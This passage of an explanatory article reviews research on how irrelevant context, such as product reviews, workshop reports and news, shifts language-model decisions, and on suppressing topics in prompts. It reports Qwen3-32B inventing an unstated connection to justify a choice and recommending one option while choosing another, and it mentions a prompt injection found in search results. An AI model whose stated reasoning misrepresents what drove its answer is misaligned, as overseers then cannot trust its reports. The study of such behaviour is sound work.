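The three closed commercial models had some of the largest shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol took the less cautious action 50.5% of the time without a report and 0.5% after reading about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 40 points in one direction and 42 in the other. On average, the closed models moved 42 points after reports of failure and 32 after reports of success, compared with 14 and 22 for the five open models. The closed models had reasoning switched off and could reply only with a letter, so these figures don't show how they behave in ordinary use.

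Small changes in presentation also mattered. In the open models, the average effect of a failure report ranged from 8 to 24 points, depending on how the researchers labelled the options and where they put the instruction to answer with a letter.

Only the open models did the other three types of task:

- **Preferences.** The models made 15 choices about housing, energy or working arrangements after reading real Reddit posts. Replacing an opinion with the opposite one changed the probability of a choice by 56 points for housing, 40 for energy and 28 for work.
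- **Products.** The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of features that weren't on the list raised the probability of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%.
- **False claims.** The models accepted or rejected nine false claims about wind energy after reading about everyday events in other fields. The probability of accepting a false claim rose from 13.7% to 28.2%, while for true statements it stayed at about 89%.

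The product test is the most convincing because the rules determine the correct answer. In one task, a shopper needs a charger that provides at least 65 watts. One costs A$49 and provides 65 watts, and the other costs A$44 but provides only 60. Reviews then praise the second charger's box, its labels and the company's polite customer service. Such praise doesn't make the charger eligible, but it raised the probability of choosing the wrong product by an average of 19 percentage points.

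Criticism of the wrong product raised it almost as much, by 17 points. Neither good nor bad reviews of the right product had much effect. Mentioning a product apparently mattered far more than praising it. This resembles contextual entrainment, but the models answered with the letter of an option, not the product's name, so repeating a word can't be the whole explanation.

### How close the passages were to the task

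Much of the material in these tests was related to the task only by topic. The table shows the largest effects alongside a control condition in which Zheng and colleagues used neutral posts on unrelated subjects.

| Task | What the added text was about | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions | A similar choice in another setting | 25 points in each direction |
| Preferences | Opinions about the same choice | 28–56 points between opposite opinions |
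| Products | Other features of one of the products | 11 points towards the wrong product |
| False claims | Events in a different field | 14 points towards acceptance |
| Preferences (control) | Unrelated matters, such as baking or astronomy | Less than 2 points |

The workshop reports are arguably weak evidence. They describe procedures that seemed fine at first and then failed, which is a slight reason to try a new folding method on ten sets. But the size of the shift seems unreasonable, especially as the reports state that they don't apply to any particular workplace.

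The passages in the false-claim test were also more similar to the claims than their subjects suggest. One false claim was that wind turbine gearbox oil has to be changed every 500 hours. The passage printed as an example describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete fluid changes, which is not evidence about turbines but is a similar maintenance problem.

Another reason to expect large effects is that the user's own message asked the model to read the document in all but the false-claim test. By Grice's maxim of relation, a person who gets a document just before a question will assume that it is meant to help. That assumption doesn't apply to text that an assistant finds through its own search.

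Zheng and colleagues partly tested this by presenting the workshop reports as the result of a tool call, as search results would be. In the five open models, the average effect of failure reports fell from 29 points to 8, and that of success reports from 21 to 10. One model, Mistral Small, became less cautious after reading about failures. The text's position changed along with its label, so either could have caused these changes. Still, the main results probably overstate how much search results influence these models.

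The unrelated posts are the study's closest match to news of a shooting in an answer about Oracle, and they barely changed the models' preferences. However, they were short and unremarkable, unlike reports of a mass shooting. The study is therefore strong evidence that models use material that gives them little or no reason to change an answer, but weak evidence that wholly unrelated material has much influence.

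Each of these replies was also only a choice between two options, so none could contain an intrusion. The study measures context contamination. Shifts of this size are also easiest to produce when a model is undecided. Tripling the odds of a choice raises its probability from 50% to 75%, but the same change would raise a 1% chance of starting an off-topic paragraph to only about 3%.

### Admitting that a passage is weak and using it anyway

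Reasoning before the answer didn't reduce the effect of reports in Qwen3-32B, the only model that Zheng and colleagues tested both with and without it, though it could have let the model work out that a report didn't apply. With reasoning on, the effect of success reports grew from 31 to 55 points. The effect of failure reports grew from 24 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then read 48 of the model's reasoning texts. In all of them, the model used the report to support its recommendation, and in 25 it did so after acknowledging that the report was limited as evidence. In one task, the arts centre could have a caption sheet proofread again or publish it after a single check. The model wrote that the report "doesn't enforce a strict rule but suggests a correlation", then treated it as support for publishing.

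In another text, the model wrote that the arts centre was "part of the same system" as the organizations in the report, though its context contained no such statement. It apparently invented a connection that would make the report relevant.

These texts come closer than anything from Grok to showing a model's judgment of relevance failing to control its answer. But a model can call evidence limited and still consider it relevant, and limited evidence can reasonably decide a close choice. The 48 texts were also not a random sample, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer. In one text, the model recommended one option and then chose the other.

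When Zheng and colleagues told the open models to evaluate external information critically, the average effect of failure reports fell from 14.1 to 8.9 points, but the average effect of success reports rose slightly, from 21.5 to 22.9. The drop for failure reports was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The warning made the models more cautious even without a report, lowering their less cautious choices from 42.7% to 34.2%. After a failure report, those choices fell by only about 3 points. The gap narrowed mainly because the starting point had moved, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that the models used the reports better. Researchers who test a warning therefore need to apply it both with and without the extra text.

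A reminder to be objective reduced the gap between opposite Reddit opinions by 15–20%, leaving most of it in place.

### Telling a model not to mention or think about something

If a model's judgment doesn't keep a subject out of its answers, an operator could forbid the subject. Trying to suppress a thought can backfire in people, since someone trying not to think of a white bear tends to think of one. Several studies have looked for the same effect in language models.

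In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with and without an instruction not to mention a particular subject. One prompt, for example, asked it to describe an arctic environment without mentioning white bears. The instruction reduced the share of replies that mentioned the subject from 10% to zero, but the replies were slightly closer in meaning to the subject than when the prompt didn't name it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

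The researchers could also detect the forbidden subject, white bears, in the model's internal activity. The signal was much stronger than when the prompt didn't mention white bears, but weaker overall than when the prompt asked the model to include them.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. The ban made the word more likely in most of the models, especially when the added text was on a related topic. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the newer models, showed little or no such effect.

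Part of this may be contextual entrainment. The comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, and presumably the forbidden word with it, so the test can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. A higher probability also doesn't mean the model will write the word, and in Ramnauth and Scassellati's test it never did.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, on whether Claude models can control their internal activity. Lindsey asked the models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the model's activity at each token matched its usual pattern for that word.

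The models' internal states matched the word more strongly when they were told to think about it, so they had some control over those states. In most of the models, though, the match stayed above its normal level even when they were told not to think about the word. The word's trace faded by the last layer, just before the model chooses the next token, in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models.

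Later work mostly confirms this. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same difference between the two instructions in 14 open models, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker difference in one more model. Because even very small models show the difference, the larger replication's researchers suspect a simple mechanism that marks some text as worth attention, rather than a model's awareness of its own thinking.

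In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, telling a model to ignore a subject left more of that subject in the model's internal state than giving no instruction. "Don't think about X" worked less well than "ignore X", and merely mentioning the subject could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

Models thus seem to control what they say better than what they represent internally. Control over words may be enough to prevent intrusions, but it is not enough to prevent context contamination, since a model can avoid mentioning an air crash and still recommend driving because of it.

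An operator who wants to keep a news story out of unrelated answers should therefore avoid naming it in the system prompt, and it is probably better to describe what a good reply contains. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task, in which models write out reasoning for an answer they already have. Telling the models not to reveal the answer tied their reasoning more closely to it, while a plan for the reasoning's structure worked better. A general instruction can also be effective, since the sentence urging restraint in HUSH-Bench nearly eliminated unrequested use of private history.

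### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A model may add irrelevant news to an answer even when it received the right question and no instruction to mention the news. It may have made no judgment about relevance, its judgment may have had little effect on the answer, or it may have counted the news as relevant because it shared a subject with the question.

One experiment could help separate them. A researcher would give a model a question with 20 passages, some useful, some on the same subject but useless, and some about an unrelated event. In a separate conversation, the model would rate each passage twice, once for whether it shares the question's subject and once for whether omitting it would make the answer worse. The researcher would then remove the passages one at a time to see which had affected the reply. In another condition, the model would rate the passages just before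 answering.

If the model doesn't judge relevance unless asked, it would rate the unrelated passages as useless when asked, but its ratings would do little to predict which passages affected the reply. Having it rate the passages first would greatly reduce their influence, because the reply could then draw on a judgment in the context. Researchers could also look for words like "irrelevant" in the model's internal state as it reads. Anthropic's tool has found unprompted assessments of this kind, including one that the search results contained a prompt injection. Finding no such words would be weaker evidence than finding them, since the tool detects only part of what a model represents.

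Even on this account, the model must select some text over other text. Kukreja and colleagues found attention heads that give little attention to unrelated text, although this doesn't prevent that text from interfering. But a head can attend more to city names after the word "capital" without the model having judged anything irrelevant.

If a model's judgment of relevance has little effect on its answers, the model would show signs of having assessed the passages without being asked, but it would still use the useless ones. Having it rate the passages before answering would change little. Researchers could confirm this by strengthening the model's internal signal for "irrelevant". If the model then used the passages less, the judgment would have been present but too weak.

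The reasoning texts in which Qwen3-32B qualified a report and then relied on it fit this account best. Other studies have found similar gaps between what models can state and what they do. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave small models three options and the information needed to identify the best one. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best option correctly, it chose that option only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

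*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) found the gap in the opposite direction, with relevant material having too little influence. Researchers placed an important disclosure, such as a company's closeness to breaching its loan terms, in up to 128,000 tokens of financial documents. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the facts correctly for all twelve companies when asked directly. At the greatest length, however, the disclosure affected its investment judgment no more than an irrelevant insertion did. As with intrusions of irrelevant material, a correct answer to a direct question is a poor guide to what influences a decision.

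If the model's standard of relevance favours shared subjects, its ratings for shared subject, rather than for usefulness, would predict which passages it used. Telling it to apply the stricter standard of usefulness would then improve both its ratings and its replies.

The charger reviews fit this account because they concern one of the products but not the shopper's requirements. The small effect of posts about baking fits it too. The account would also explain a mention of the Bondi Beach shooting in an answer about the beach's tides in 1985. It can't explain the Oracle reply, because the company and the shooting have no subject in common.

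Features unrelated to either standard can also matter. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models cited the right document less accurately when it was in a language other than English and an irrelevant document was in English. More than one of the explanations can be true, since a model might judge passages by subject in one task and make no judgment in another.

### Checking relevance before the reply

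Whichever explanation is right, an operator can use one model call to filter out irrelevant passages and a second to write the reply from the rest. Zheng and colleagues propose something similar, in which the model makes the final decision in a fresh context that contains only the user's criteria, the relevant facts and their sources. They have not tested it, and they warn that the selection step could omit or distort important facts.

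The main advantage is that the reply no longer depends on the model's ability to ignore what it has read. A story that never enters the second context can't appear in the reply or subtly bias it. The *In RAG We Trust?* result is also encouraging, since that model always refused to answer from off-topic passages when its instructions made relevance the deciding question.

How well the check works depends on its standard for relevance. Checking whether a passage is about the products under comparison would keep the reviews of the 60-watt charger, while checking whether it could change which product meets the requirements should discard them. Also checking whether the passage could change what the user should do would keep the report of an attack near somebody's picnic spot.

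Specialized material is harder for a model to judge. *EvidenT* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.3 between a model's relevance ratings and human ones for passages about a company's internal affairs, and concluded that the task needed subject expertise. A model's relevance check might correctly reject the day's news but also throw out a technical document the user needs.

Those losses could easily outweigh the benefit. As an invented example, suppose 20 in 100,000 replies contain an intrusion, and the check prevents 19 of them but also discards each useful passage with a probability of 3%. If each question comes with ten useful passages, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. The operator would prevent 19 intrusions but remove something useful from about 26,000 contexts. Many of the lost passages would duplicate others, but when intrusions are rare, even a small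 error rate on useful material matters more than the share of intrusions the check catches.

A narrower check would avoid most of this drawback. The operator could keep a list of the day's dominant events and test only the passages that mention one of them. Articles on Oracle's debt would then skip the test, while a report on a shooting would be kept only if it was relevant to the question. The list should stay out of the context in which the model writes its reply.

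The relevance check would also have to cover news that reached the context without a search. It could catch some errors in the surrounding software too. If Grok's system had attached another user's search results to the Oracle question, the check would have rejected all of them. But it would have accepted them if the system had also swapped in that user's question, because the results would have matched it.
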